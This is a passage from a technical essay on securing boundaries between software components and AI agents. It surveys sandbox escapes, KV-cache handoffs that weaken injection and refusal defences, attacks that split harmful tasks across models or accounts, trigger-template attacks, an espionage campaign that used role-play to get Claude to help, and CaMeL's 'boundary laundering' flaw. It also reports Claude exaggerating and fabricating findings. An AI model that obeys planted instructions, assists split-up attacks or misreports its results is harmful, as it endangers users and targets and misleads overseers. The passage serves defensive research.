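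| What the compromised component could cause | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Another component reads the wrong memory | 400 |
| Another component crashes by following an empty pointer | 298 |
| Another component writes to the wrong memory | 184 |
| Another component mismanages its supply of memory | 102 |
| Another component executes the wrong code | 15 |

The figures add up to more than 629 because 224 flaws had more than one effect. In over 70% of the reading flaws and 66% of the writing flaws, the compromised component could choose the address.

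The tests ran on undivided applications, so most of these flaws would matter only if someone divided the software without redesigning the interface. A crash also doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. But ConfFuzz reached only part of many interfaces and did not test for leaks of confidential data, so it must have missed some flaws.

Code written for trusted callers fails when a caller is compromised, as in the image-processing program ImageMagick. It uses the Ghostscript library, which has a history of serious flaws, so one research project put Ghostscript in a sandbox. Ghostscript can still send ImageMagick a message by supplying the text, its length and the address to copy it to. ImageMagick copies the text without checking the address or the length. That is harmless while Ghostscript works properly, but a compromised Ghostscript can make ImageMagick write anything anywhere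 in its own memory. The sandbox doesn't prevent this because ImageMagick does the writing.

Secrets can leak in a similar way. Several projects have isolated the part of the encryption library OpenSSL that handles private keys. The caller tells this part's encryption function where to find the text and the key. A hostile caller can give the private key's location as the text's location, supply its own key, and then decrypt the result to get the private key. Lefeuvre and colleagues say that to prevent this, the isolated part must keep a record of which locations hold valid keys and check that the text doesn't overlap them.

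A small interface was no safer than a large one. Apache's interface for add-on modules has a single function but had 71 flaws, because each call passes a structure with more than 75 fields, many of which point to other internal data. Isolating only a text-formatting library inside one such module, instead of the whole module, reduced flaws by a factor of 5.5. The interfaces without flaws carried data in only one direction, for example to a logging library.

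In a third of the combinations with an untrusted library or module, the bad data crashed more than one other component. For example, the download tool curl passed altered values from its HTTP library to its encryption library, which crashed even though the two libraries never communicate directly. The code in the middle may lack the information needed to check such values, and the encryption library receives them from a component it can reasonably trust.

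### Escapes from Chrome's sandbox

Browser developers design their internal boundaries with attackers in mind, but attackers still find ways through. Chrome runs each web page in a renderer, a process with very few rights that has to ask a more privileged browser process to do anything else. Kaspersky's *APT reports* describes infections that the company detected in March 2025, which began when people clicked personalised links in phishing emails and required nothing more than opening the page in Chrome. Intruder's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) lists Russian media, educational institutions and government organisations as the targets.

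The attackers escaped through Mojo, the libraries that carry messages between Chrome's processes. Security Affairs reports that they misused Windows pseudo handles. A handle is a number that a program uses to refer to something such as a file or a thread, which is a running sequence of instructions. An ordinary handle always refers to the same thing within a process, but the pseudo handle −2 refers to whichever thread is using it. It therefore refers to a different thread in the browser process than in the renderer, just as "me" refers to a different person when somebody else reads a letter aloud. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori*, the flaw let the attackers run code in the browser process. Google fixed it quickly, and Firefox's developers then found a related flaw in their own browser.

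A boundary rule can also be too coarse to capture what its designer meant. On macOS, Chrome let its sandboxed graphics process contact the system service that draws windows. *CVE-2026-106378*, by the security-testing company PWNAI, explains that the rule controlled which service the process could contact, but not which requests it could send. The service also accepts simulated keystrokes, which PWNAI used to open a program outside the sandbox.

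Finding such flaws has become much cheaper. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW used AI agents to build a complete attack on Chrome in six days, for about $40,000 in model charges. XBOW estimates that this would have taken four people six to nine months before language models. The last step exploited Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the sandbox and inspects the memory of a renderer that should be frozen. The handler treated a failed read of that memory as reliable information about it. Google paid XBOW $250,000 for the report.

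### Handoffs in plain language

HTTP/1.1 has a written specification, even if servers depart from it. A message in plain language has no fixed grammar, so there may be no correct interpretation for two agents to agree on. How an agent interprets a message also depends on what else it has read. In the earlier notation, the checking agent computes $f(m, c_1)$ and the acting agent computes $g(m, c_2)$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their contexts. The results can differ even if both agents run on the same model.

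Suppose the shop has a filter model check each ticket on its own. A customer asks for "the same as last time", which looks harmless. The orchestrator also reads the account notes, which contain a false claim from an earlier ticket that the shop refunds this customer without asking for the goods back. Like Chrome's −2, "last time" is interpreted differently by each component because each has different context.

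Summaries cause a different problem because they leave things out. "Refund this order if the parcel comes back" and "Refund this order" may both become "customer requests a refund". An agent that sees only the summary can't treat the two messages differently, however capable it is. A summary can also omit a warning or the fact that a claim came from a stranger. CrewAI's coding agent, for example, left its warnings beside the code and reported only success.

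### Passing a model's internal state

Some researchers pass information between models without using text. When a model reads a passage, it computes numbers that represent each fragment of text in context and stores them in a key-value cache, which it consults as it writes. A program called a mapper can translate one model's cache into a form another model can use, so the second model doesn't have to process the passage itself. NVIDIA's mapper cut that processing time by a factor of 2.7 to 25 and kept 73% to 98% of the receiving model's accuracy.

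The receiving model then relies on another model's interpretation of text it has never processed. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether the receiving model's protections still work. They used pairs of models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral 3 families, with four types of mapper, each trained on two collections of text, for 24 settings in total.

The prompt injection test used Meta-SecAlign-8B, a Llama model that Meta's researchers had trained to ignore instructions in a part of the input reserved for untrusted data. A smaller, undefended model read the untrusted content and passed its cache through each of the eight Llama mappers. The test of harmful requests used 240 requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

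| Test | Receiving model reads the text itself | Receiving model gets a translated cache |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a planted instruction to print a certain word | 0.4% | 1.9% to 44.2% |
| Carries out a planted task while answering a question | 2.1% | 6.7% to 20.1% |
| Complies with harmful requests, with an ordinary source model | 18.8% to 30.0% | From 15.8 points lower to 24.6 points higher |
| Complies with harmful requests, with a source model stripped of its safety training | 18.8% to 30.0% | 16.3 to 45.4 points higher |

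The 1.9% is misleadingly low because the model often refused the whole request with that mapper. The other seven mappers gave 12.5% or more. For harmful requests from an ordinary source, the handoff significantly weakened the receiving model's refusals in 13 of the 24 settings, even with no attacker involved. When a published jailbreak template (standard wording that gets models to drop their refusals) was added, compliance was up to 69.2 percentage points higher with the handoff than without it.

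Translation errors can't explain most of the injection result. In one test, Baser and colleagues removed the mapper and had the undefended version of the same Llama model read the text. Meta-SecAlign-8B could use the resulting cache directly and kept its normal abilities, but it followed 31.9% of the planted instructions, close to the undefended model's 34.7%. Its protection worked mainly while it was reading, so it lost most of that protection when another model read the text instead.

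The team also designed a defence, HandoffGuard, which applies a small learned correction to each incoming cache. It brought compliance with harmful requests to within 4.5 points of normal when the source model had no safety training. It did less well against planted instructions, where one version reduced the attack success rate from 29.6% to 10.0%, partly by making the model refuse more often. A stricter version reduced the rate to zero, but the model refused 94% of the inputs with planted instructions and 18% of the clean ones. Attackers who knew the guard's weights could train a source model to defeat it, and then got answers to 73–88% of harmful requests.

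The experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and this kind of handoff is only starting to appear in commercial services. But a designer who passes text can make a similar mistake by pairing a well-defended orchestrator with a cheap ticket reader. The orchestrator's training can't help it resist an instruction that the ticket reader has already followed, or notice a detail that the summary left out. In the OMNI-LEAK experiments, a strong orchestrator similarly failed to make up for weak specialists.

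### What strict message formats can fix

One remedy is to give agents' messages a fixed format, as HTTP/2 did for web requests. A refund request might consist of an order number, a whole number of cents and a reason, which would remove the ambiguity of "150,00". The format has to be strict in every detail. JSON, which agents commonly use to call tools, doesn't specify which value to use when a field appears twice, so a checking program might use the first and the refund tool the second. Rejecting such a message is safer than guessing which value was intended.

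Even when the format is fixed, if the reason is free text, the ticket's author can still influence it, and the refund agent may follow instructions in it. Lefeuvre and colleagues describe the same limit in conventional software. A program can automatically check that a piece of text ends where it should, but this doesn't show whether the receiving function will treat part of the text as a command. Whether a value is valid depends on what the receiving component does with it. The command filter in Google's ADK repository had the same weakness because it approved programs by name, although one of them could start other programs.

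The shop could replace the free text with a choice of eight reason codes. If a capability also limits the request to the customer's own order, and the amount can't exceed $200, there are only 160,000 possible requests (8 codes × 20,000 amounts in whole cents). Each one is a refund of at most $200 on that order, so no wording in the ticket can make the refund agent do anything worse. The ticket reader may still accept a false claim and cause the orchestrator to choose "confirmed double charge". The shop will also need a person, or an agent that reads free text, to handle complaints that fit none of the eight codes.

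## Harmful tasks divided into pieces that look harmless

The shop's $200 limit applies to one refund at a time. A customer who wants $1,000 back for goods that arrived safely can stay within the limit by opening five tickets and claiming $200 in each. The shop can prevent this by keeping a running total for each order. But if a fraudster places twenty orders under twenty names, nothing in the refund agent's data connects them.

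Least privilege limits what an attacker can steal through an agent, but it also limits what the agent can notice. When a task is harmful only as a whole, an agent that handles one piece may have no reason to refuse, even if it fully understands that piece.

### Deposits below the threshold

Banks in many countries have to report cash deposits above a certain size. Money launderers avoid these reports by splitting cash into smaller deposits, a technique called structuring or smurfing. If the threshold is $10,000, a criminal with $90,000 can have ten helpers each deposit $9,000 at a different bank, then send the money through several more accounts to one the criminal controls. Each bank sees only a deposit of a size that a busy restaurant might make. Lowering the threshold would produce more reports about honest businesses, and the criminal could respond by hiring more helpers.

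The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, tested how much more money laundering banks could detect by analysing their payments together. Real payment records are confidential, so BIS's *Project Aurora* (2023) used artificial ones, covering two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses who banked with 29 institutions in six countries. The project team planted two kinds of laundering in the data, smurfing and layering. In layering, money spreads through a growing number of accounts and then comes together again.

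The team compared what a single bank, a whole country and all six countries together could detect. Single banks using fixed rules, as many do, found at most 25% of the launderers. A graph neural network, a model that learns from the pattern of connections between accounts, found about 80% using data from all six countries.

Part of that improvement came from the better method rather than from sharing. Most of the machine learning models trained on labelled examples cut false alarms by about 40% even when each bank worked alone, and by about 75% with a national view. But a bank working alone could identify only some of the accounts in a scheme and couldn't see how they were connected.

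The team then tried to get the same benefit without exposing customers' data. It combined encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it, random noise added to payment details, and federated learning, in which banks train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of their records.

| Arrangement | What the banks share | Launderers found | Fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
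| Each bank alone, with fixed rules | Nothing | Up to 25% | Benchmark |
| Federated learning only | Model updates | 60–70% | 40% |
| National pools | Protected records, within each country | About 60% | Nearly 80% |
| National pools with federated learning | Protected records within each country; model updates across borders | About 70% | Nearly 80% |
| One international pool | Protected records, across borders | About 75% | 80% |

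Federated learning revealed the least about customers and still found many individual launderers, but it could miss the links between them. The international pool was best at finding whole networks. Encrypting all the data was impractical because the encrypted records were too large, so the team encrypted only the identifying details and added noise to the rest.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. The team designed the laundering schemes itself and assumed that every bank keeps complete records in the same format. It also assumed that launderers never change their methods, but real launderers would adapt to a new detection system.

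### What banks can share

A 2001 law lets American banks share information about suspected laundering. In 2024, Singapore's central bank launched COSMIC, a platform that lets six large banks share information about customers who show warning signs. Such schemes help when at least one bank is already suspicious. They are less useful against the ten deposits of $9,000, because no bank has a reason to ask the others. To detect those deposits, banks would have to pool records of ordinary-looking payments, nearly all of which are made by honest people.

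Aurora's techniques reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. Encrypted records are not anonymous, since whoever holds the key can link them to a person again. Someone with outside information might identify people despite the noise, and an attacker might reconstruct some of the original data from model updates. An innocent customer can also lose their account after a false alarm, because banks sometimes drop customers to reduce their own risk.

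BIS lists legal, regulatory and data protection problems that banks would have to solve before using such a system, and its *Project Aurora Phase 2* aims to work through them with public and private partners. BIS has also explored how to find criminal patterns in a payment system using as few data points as possible.

### Combining models that are safe on their own

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that attackers can divide work among language models in a similar way. They considered an attacker with access to a highly capable model that refuses malicious requests and a much less capable one that will do almost anything. The attacker gives the difficult, harmless part of a task to the first model and the easy, malicious part to the second.

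In one test, the attacker wanted working programs that each contained a particular security flaw. Using Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together, the attacker succeeded in 43% of 300 cases, compared with at most about 3% using either model alone. The attacker asked Claude 3 Opus, the more capable model, only for an ordinary program and didn't reveal its purpose. Better refusal training wouldn't have helped, because the model received no request it should have refused.

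The pair of models with the largest gain went from a 3% success rate to 43%. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4, rather than human experts, judged the results, which could have introduced errors, though probably not enough to explain the largest gain.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) made a harder test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They kept only questions that well-protected models refused and weak models got wrong, so that an attacker would need help from a protected model. On 50 multiple-choice biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1% of the time when asked directly, because it refused almost all of them. When a weak model split each question into harmless-looking ones and combined GPT-5's answers, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 19% for the best of four ordinary jailbreaks.

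Guessing accounts for some of the 51%. For models that refused less often, jailbreaks were frequently as effective as splitting the task. Splitting helps most against a model that is otherwise hard to misuse.

Requests for the pieces of a harmful task can be impossible to tell from honest ones. Brown and colleagues describe fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. The fraudsters asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

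*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) extends this kind of testing to agents that carry out tasks across several online services. Each step in its benchmark is harmless alone, and later steps depend on earlier ones. In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator may split a harmful task for the attacker, and models tend to refuse less often when given only part of such a task.

### A trigger and a hidden template

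An attacker can also divide the attack itself into two parts that do little separately. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies a system whose orchestrator splits a user's request and sends each part to a remote agent, which another company may run. The attacker hides a template in one remote agent's instructions that is meant to stay inactive until a trigger phrase arrives. The attacker also controls the user's request and puts the trigger phrase in one part of it. The attack works only if the orchestrator sends that part to the compromised agent.

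Arif and colleagues tested a star, a chain and a branching network in which work moves along several paths but never returns to an earlier agent. They compared a basic version of the attack with one that optimised the positions of the trigger and the template, and how strongly the trigger influenced the orchestrator's choice of agent.

| Model | Basic attack: average (range across networks) | Optimised attack: average (range across networks) |
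|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 23% (10–40%) | 60% (40–100%) |
| Mistral 7B | 30% (10–40%) | 60% (40–100%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% (20–40%) | 65% (30–100%) |

No arrangement was consistently the safest. The basic attack worked best in the branching network with Gemma, for example, but worst there with Mistral.

Arif and colleagues simulated the orchestrator's choices with a formula, and their optimised results rest on the generous assumption that the attacker can tune how strongly the trigger attracts requests to the compromised agent. When they raised that setting from 0 to 0.8 in a test with GPT-5 mini, the success rate rose from 22% to 73%. Unit 42 showed on Amazon Bedrock that wording can steer a real orchestrator, but the simulation doesn't establish how far an innocent-looking phrase could do so.

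The two halves were also probably not always harmless alone. With GPT-5 mini, either half by itself caused the harmful behaviour in only 2–5% of runs. Arif and colleagues describe such false activations as near zero throughout, but in some of their main results for the smaller models, the template activated without the trigger in 20–50% of runs. A company that tested such an agent by itself would have a good chance of noticing the harmful behaviour.

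The team also tried Prompt Guard and four versions of Llama Guard, which classify text as safe or unsafe. These filters caught some of the basic attacks but far fewer of the optimised ones, and the smaller filters caught almost none. Each filter checked one message at a time, so it could detect an odd phrase in the request or an answer from the compromised agent, but not the connection between the phrase and the template.

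Restricting the agents' tools and giving each agent only its own part of the request lowered the success rate but didn't stop the attack. Limiting what each agent received was unlikely to stop it, because the trigger was in the part meant for the compromised agent. The filters may do better against real attacks, because the compromised agent in these tests only had to print a marker word, which gives a filter less to detect than stolen data would.

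### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who divided real intrusions into smaller tasks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

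The attackers' software broke each intrusion into tasks such as looking for vulnerabilities, testing passwords and extracting data, then assigned them to separate Claude agents. Security firms do similar work for clients, so each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the overall attack and combined the results. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

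The operators deceived Claude both by splitting up the work and by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls the role-play about security testing the key to getting Claude to take part. The report does not include enough information to separate the effects of the two deceptions. With the cover story, an agent might have done the same work even if it had seen all the tasks together.

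Security researchers outside Anthropic questioned how autonomous the campaign was. They also objected that the report contained no technical evidence, such as network addresses or malware signatures, that other defenders could check. The estimate of 80–90% is Anthropic's own, and the company could see only the attackers' use of Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

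These objections mostly concern how much Claude accomplished. The account of how the attackers divided the work is plausible, but it too comes only from Anthropic.

Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic could see the pattern because all the agents ran on its service. If the attackers had spread the tasks over several companies' models, each company would have seen less of it. In a later analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they orchestrate AI, not by their technical skill.

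### Who can see the whole task

A defender can look for divided tasks by keeping a record across conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tests a system that combines a user's sessions. Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks in the test set, compared with 44.6% for a model that judged each session separately.

Magnet starts from a list of the components that various attacks require. After each session $j$, a model records which components the user obtained as a row of ones and zeros, $v_j$. The user's overall record is

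$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

which has a one wherever any session had a one. Magnet raises an alert when the record contains enough of the components for some attack. An attacker can't dilute the record with harmless conversations, because a one never turns back into a zero. However, experts have to list the components in advance, and Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used a single account.

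Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, asked what happens when attackers use many accounts that the service cannot connect. Suppose a task has several necessary pieces, and for the piece that is rarest among honest users, the service receives $d$ honest requests for each one from the attacker. If the service can't tell these requests apart, it can stop the attacker with probability $r$ only by refusing each honest request with the same probability. This costs an average of $B = dr$ honest refusals. An attacker who gets one attempt therefore succeeds with probability

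$$1 - r = 1 - \frac{B}{d}.$$

If $d$ is 20, halving the attacker's chance of success requires refusing ten honest requests for every attack. A better model can't improve this tradeoff, because the requests differ only in what people will do with the answers.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 programming tasks, split into 365 pieces, and 11,393 legitimate requests for the same pieces. They wanted a defence that refused at most 1% of those legitimate requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives results for attackers who had one attempt at each piece.

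| What the defence can do | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| Best of eight practical defences within both limits | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Recognise every piece perfectly, with a separate record for each identity | 100% if the attacker keeps changing identity | 0% |
| Recognise every piece perfectly, with one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
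| See who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

Both defences with perfect recognition fail. The one that keeps separate records misses attackers who change identity, and the one that keeps a shared record treats unrelated customers as one suspect. Only the last defence solves the problem, but it requires information that no real service has.

A service can do better if it recognises returning honest users, because it can then be stricter with newcomers. In the most favourable case, an ideal defence stopped every attack limited to one attempt while refusing only 0.8% of the matching legitimate requests. But attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Sun and colleagues built this traffic themselves, so the figures don't measure how often real attackers and honest users overlap.

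Requiring verified identities or charging for each new account would make it harder for attackers to hide behind many accounts, but it would also exclude some people who can't pay or who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

The shop has an advantage over a public AI service because it runs all of its own agents and can label every handoff with the ticket that caused it. A monitor could then follow a request through the system and compare it with other tickets. But the monitor would need to bring together complaints, account details and refunds that the shop had deliberately kept apart. An attacker who got into the monitor could read all of them, even if the monitor couldn't issue refunds.

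The shop could reduce this risk by giving the monitor less data. Magnet's long-term record, for instance, needs only ones and zeros, although a model still has to read each session to produce them. The shop's monitor might receive only the order number, the refund amount and a code for the payment card. It could then detect twenty refunds to one card, but not refunds to twenty cards whose owners share a delivery address.

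## Why individually secure agents can form an insecure system

Suppose the shop tests its agents one at a time and finds that each follows a certain security rule. The whole system may still break it, depending on the rule. If no agent can send email, the four together can't either. But if the rule is that no agent may both read customers' accounts and send email, the four together can still do both, because one can read an account and pass the contents to another that emails them.

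A property $P$ is composable if connecting two components that have it always produces a system that has it:

$$P(A) \text{ and } P(B) \implies P(A \parallel B),$$

where $A \parallel B$ is the system formed by connecting $A$ and $B$. In the 1980s, researchers working on computers for military secrets found that a natural definition of confidentiality is not composable. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found the same problem in one of the strictest defences against prompt injection.

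### Noninterference

The military researchers wanted to prove that a computer shared by people with different clearances would not leak secrets to people who weren't cleared to see them. They started from noninterference. SRI's *Computer security theory of noninterference* defines one part of a system as not interfering with another if nothing the first part does can influence what the second part later sees. If a system's outputs depend only on its inputs, you can test this by deleting all the secret inputs and checking whether the public outputs stay the same.

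This test doesn't work for a partly random system, because its outputs may change anyway. Researchers therefore also used a looser property called deducibility security, which requires that nothing a public user sees lets them rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

*Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) examines what happens to such properties when systems are connected. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, including McCullough, 1996) gives an example with two machines, A and B. Each machine may send secret messages at random, and it counts the secret messages it sends and receives. At some point A sends B a public "stop" signal, and each machine then publicly announces whether its count up to that point was odd or even.

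Each machine is secure on its own because every sequence of secret inputs is consistent with either announcement. If a machine announces "odd", for example, a secret user may have entered one message, or may have entered none while the machine sent one at random.

Now connect the machines so that each one's random messages go to the other. Let $s$ be the number of secret messages that pass between them before the signal, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the numbers that secret users enter from outside. A announces whether $s + e_A$ is odd or even, and B does the same for $s + e_B$. A public user who compares the announcements learns whether

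$$(s + e_A) - (s + e_B) = e_A - e_B$$

is odd or even. If four messages pass between the machines and a secret user enters one into A, then A announces "odd" and B announces "even". The public user now knows that somebody entered at least one secret message.

The random messages hid the secret inputs, but once the machines are connected, both count the same random messages, which cancel out. The leak is only one bit, but Brackin and colleagues note that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one.

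### Properties that survive connection

The example depends on feedback: what a component sends out can affect what it later receives. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is composable without feedback, and gave a way to connect components safely when there is feedback. Most multi-agent systems have feedback. For instance, the shop's orchestrator reads replies from the agents it instructs.

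McCullough's own solution was a stronger property called restrictiveness, which *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) showed to be composable. It applies to any two states of a machine that differ only in secret information. If the inputs the machine receives in the two states look the same to a public user, it must be able to produce outputs that also look the same to that user and end in states that still differ only in secret information. The machine must also accept any input at any time.

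A secret input to a restrictive machine therefore can't change anything that affects its later public behaviour. Machines A and B fail this requirement because a secret input changes whether the count is odd or even. A random message may reverse the change, but the stop signal may arrive first.

Two copies of a connected system that differ only in their secrets show why restrictiveness is composable. When machine A in the first copy produces an output, A in the second copy can produce one that looks the same to a public user. If part of that output goes to B, both copies of B receive inputs that look the same, and because B is also restrictive, the two copies of B remain indistinguishable to that user. The same argument applies when B sends something to A.

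This proof assumes that A and B agree on which messages are secret. If A sends a message as secret and B treats it as public, the proof fails, no matter how carefully each machine was verified.

Other properties besides restrictiveness are composable. McLean (1994) compared several in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* and recommended separability as a simpler alternative. Separability requires every possible secret history to be compatible with every possible public one, and systems that have it keep it when connected, with or without feedback. But it also prevents a secret program from responding to public information, even though such responses are harmless and often useful. Restrictiveness, in turn, forbids machines like A and B that leak nothing on their own.

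### One model plans and another reads

With AI agents, the danger is mostly that untrusted text will influence actions, not that secrets will influence public outputs. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*, Willison (2023) proposed preventing this by dividing an assistant between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them.

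If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a label and returns only the label to the privileged model, which then requests a summary of the text stored under that label. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it under a second label and shows it to the user. An instruction planted in the email can distort the summary, but it never reaches the model that can use tools.

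This design applies least privilege within a single agent, much as OpenSSH's developers applied it within a single server. The shop's ticket reader resembles the quarantined model, but the shop breaks Willison's central rule because its orchestrator reads the ticket reader's summaries. Willison makes an exception for outputs that the controller can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories.

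Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. The proposal also relies on the user's input being trustworthy, so an attacker can defeat it by persuading the user to paste in malicious text.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's researchers found another weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model sensibly plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, so text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though it has followed the plan exactly.

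DeepMind's solution was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python before any model reads the untrusted data. A special interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which others. Each value carries tags that record where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. A policy might allow email only to trusted addresses, in which case the interpreter would block the message to "Bob" or ask the user to approve it.

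CaMeL offers two kinds of protection. The program fixes which tools the agent can call and under what conditions, and the policies limit what data the agent can pass to those tools. The protection from policies depends on someone writing good ones and on users not approving every request out of habit.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded, but CaMeL used almost three times as much text.

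### Three protected agents and a planted instruction

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether its protection holds when one CaMeL agent calls another. They define a control-flow plan as a program written in advance that determines which tools the system will call, and in what order, for any results the tools might return. An agent or system has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

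Their example has an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that can send email and Slack messages. Each is a complete CaMeL agent with its own planner and quarantined model, and all of them run on GPT-5.2. The user asks the system to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all the job applicants. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the information to an outside address as well.

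The orchestrator's planner sees only the user's request. In simplified form, it writes this program:

```
info    = database_agent("Get all information about job applicants")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", info)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. The database agent's planner writes a program with a single query. The query returns the applicants' details along with the planted instruction, but the planner never sees the result.
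2. The orchestrator's interpreter stores the database agent's answer as a value. The orchestrator's planner doesn't see it either.
3. The quarantined model summarises the answer, and the planted instruction survives in the summary.
4. The program joins the summary to the words "Send this summary to Julie on Slack" and sends the result to the notification agent.
5. The notification agent treats everything the orchestrator sends as its user's request. Its planner reads the planted instruction as part of that request and writes a program with two steps: send the Slack message, then email the attacker.

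The first two agents run exactly the same programs whether or not the attack is present. The third follows a plan based on what it received as its user's instruction, so it also has control-flow integrity by its own standard. But the system as a whole sent an email that its actual user never requested. Triedman and colleagues would call this control-flow hijacking. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the mechanism boundary laundering, because the text enters the boundary as untrusted data and leaves as a trusted instruction.

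The two sides of the boundary labelled the same message differently, a case the proof for restrictiveness doesn't cover. McCullough's machines were worse in one respect, because they leaked even though they agreed on every label.

Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the agents in this test no policies on what data their tools could accept, because any particular choice would have been arbitrary. A policy that forbade all outside email would have stopped the attack, but one that allowed email to addresses supplied by the user probably would not have, because the notification agent received the attacker's address in what appeared to be the user's request.

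Protecting each agent separately stops attacks that must change the plan of the agent that first reads the planted text. For example, it blocked the OMNI-LEAK attack in all five trials because the database agent could no longer add a query for private data.

### When control-flow integrity composes

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that the applicant example reflects a general problem. Their theorem covers systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent calls the agents below it as tools and treats the agent above it as its user. Any such system with at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data lacks control-flow integrity, even if every individual agent has that property.

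The theorem assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible:

- For any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- For any two tools an agent has, some request makes the agent call the first and then use its result in what it sends to the second. The two may be the same tool called twice, and calling another agent counts as using a tool.

In the proof, if the agent that reads untrusted data has another agent below it in the tree, some request makes the upper agent call its tool and put the result into an instruction to the lower agent. The lower agent's plan then depends on untrusted data.

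If there is no agent below the reader, there must be one above it. Some request makes the upper agent ask the reader for the data, then call the reader again with an instruction that contains the first answer. The reader's second plan then depends on the data it returned the first time, so putting the exposed agent at the bottom of the tree doesn't help if the agent above can call it twice.

Both assumptions describe what people want from a general-purpose assistant. A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up some flexibility, for example by allowing the orchestrator to send only fixed instructions. The theorem also implies only that at least one request makes a plan depend on untrusted data. Such requests may be rare, and the planner may not obey whatever an attacker has planted.

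### Multi-CaMeL's two channels

Peters-Gill and colleagues' solution, multi-CaMeL, keeps most of the flexibility by splitting each call between agents into two channels. One carries an instruction, which the receiving agent's planner reads. The other carries data, which that planner can refer to by name but can't see. In the applicant example, the last line of the orchestrator's program becomes:

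```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables = {"summary": summary}
)
```

The notification agent's planner writes a program that fetches the value called "summary" and sends it to Julie. The summary still contains the planted instruction, so Julie may receive some odd text, but no planner has read the instruction.

The planners have instructions to use the data channel, but the protection doesn't rely on them obeying, because the interpreter rejects any call whose message depends on a tool's output. The interpreter also keeps each value's tags when the value passes to another agent, so a policy about who may read the applicants' details can apply throughout the system.

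With this rule, every planner works only from trusted text. Replacing each call to another agent in the orchestrator's plan with that agent's plan, and continuing down the tree, produces a single plan for the whole system. This plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, as control-flow integrity requires.

### MultiAgentDojo

To measure the effect, the team built MultiAgentDojo from AgentDojo's 35 attack goals and 97 ordinary tasks, which cover office work, banking, Slack and travel. They divided the tools for each area among two to four specialist agents and added an orchestrator. This made the tasks no harder on average. Unprotected models completed 71.7% of them, compared with 71.0% in the original benchmark.

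The next table shows how often attacks succeeded, based on 949 combinations of a task and an attack for each model and arrangement.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
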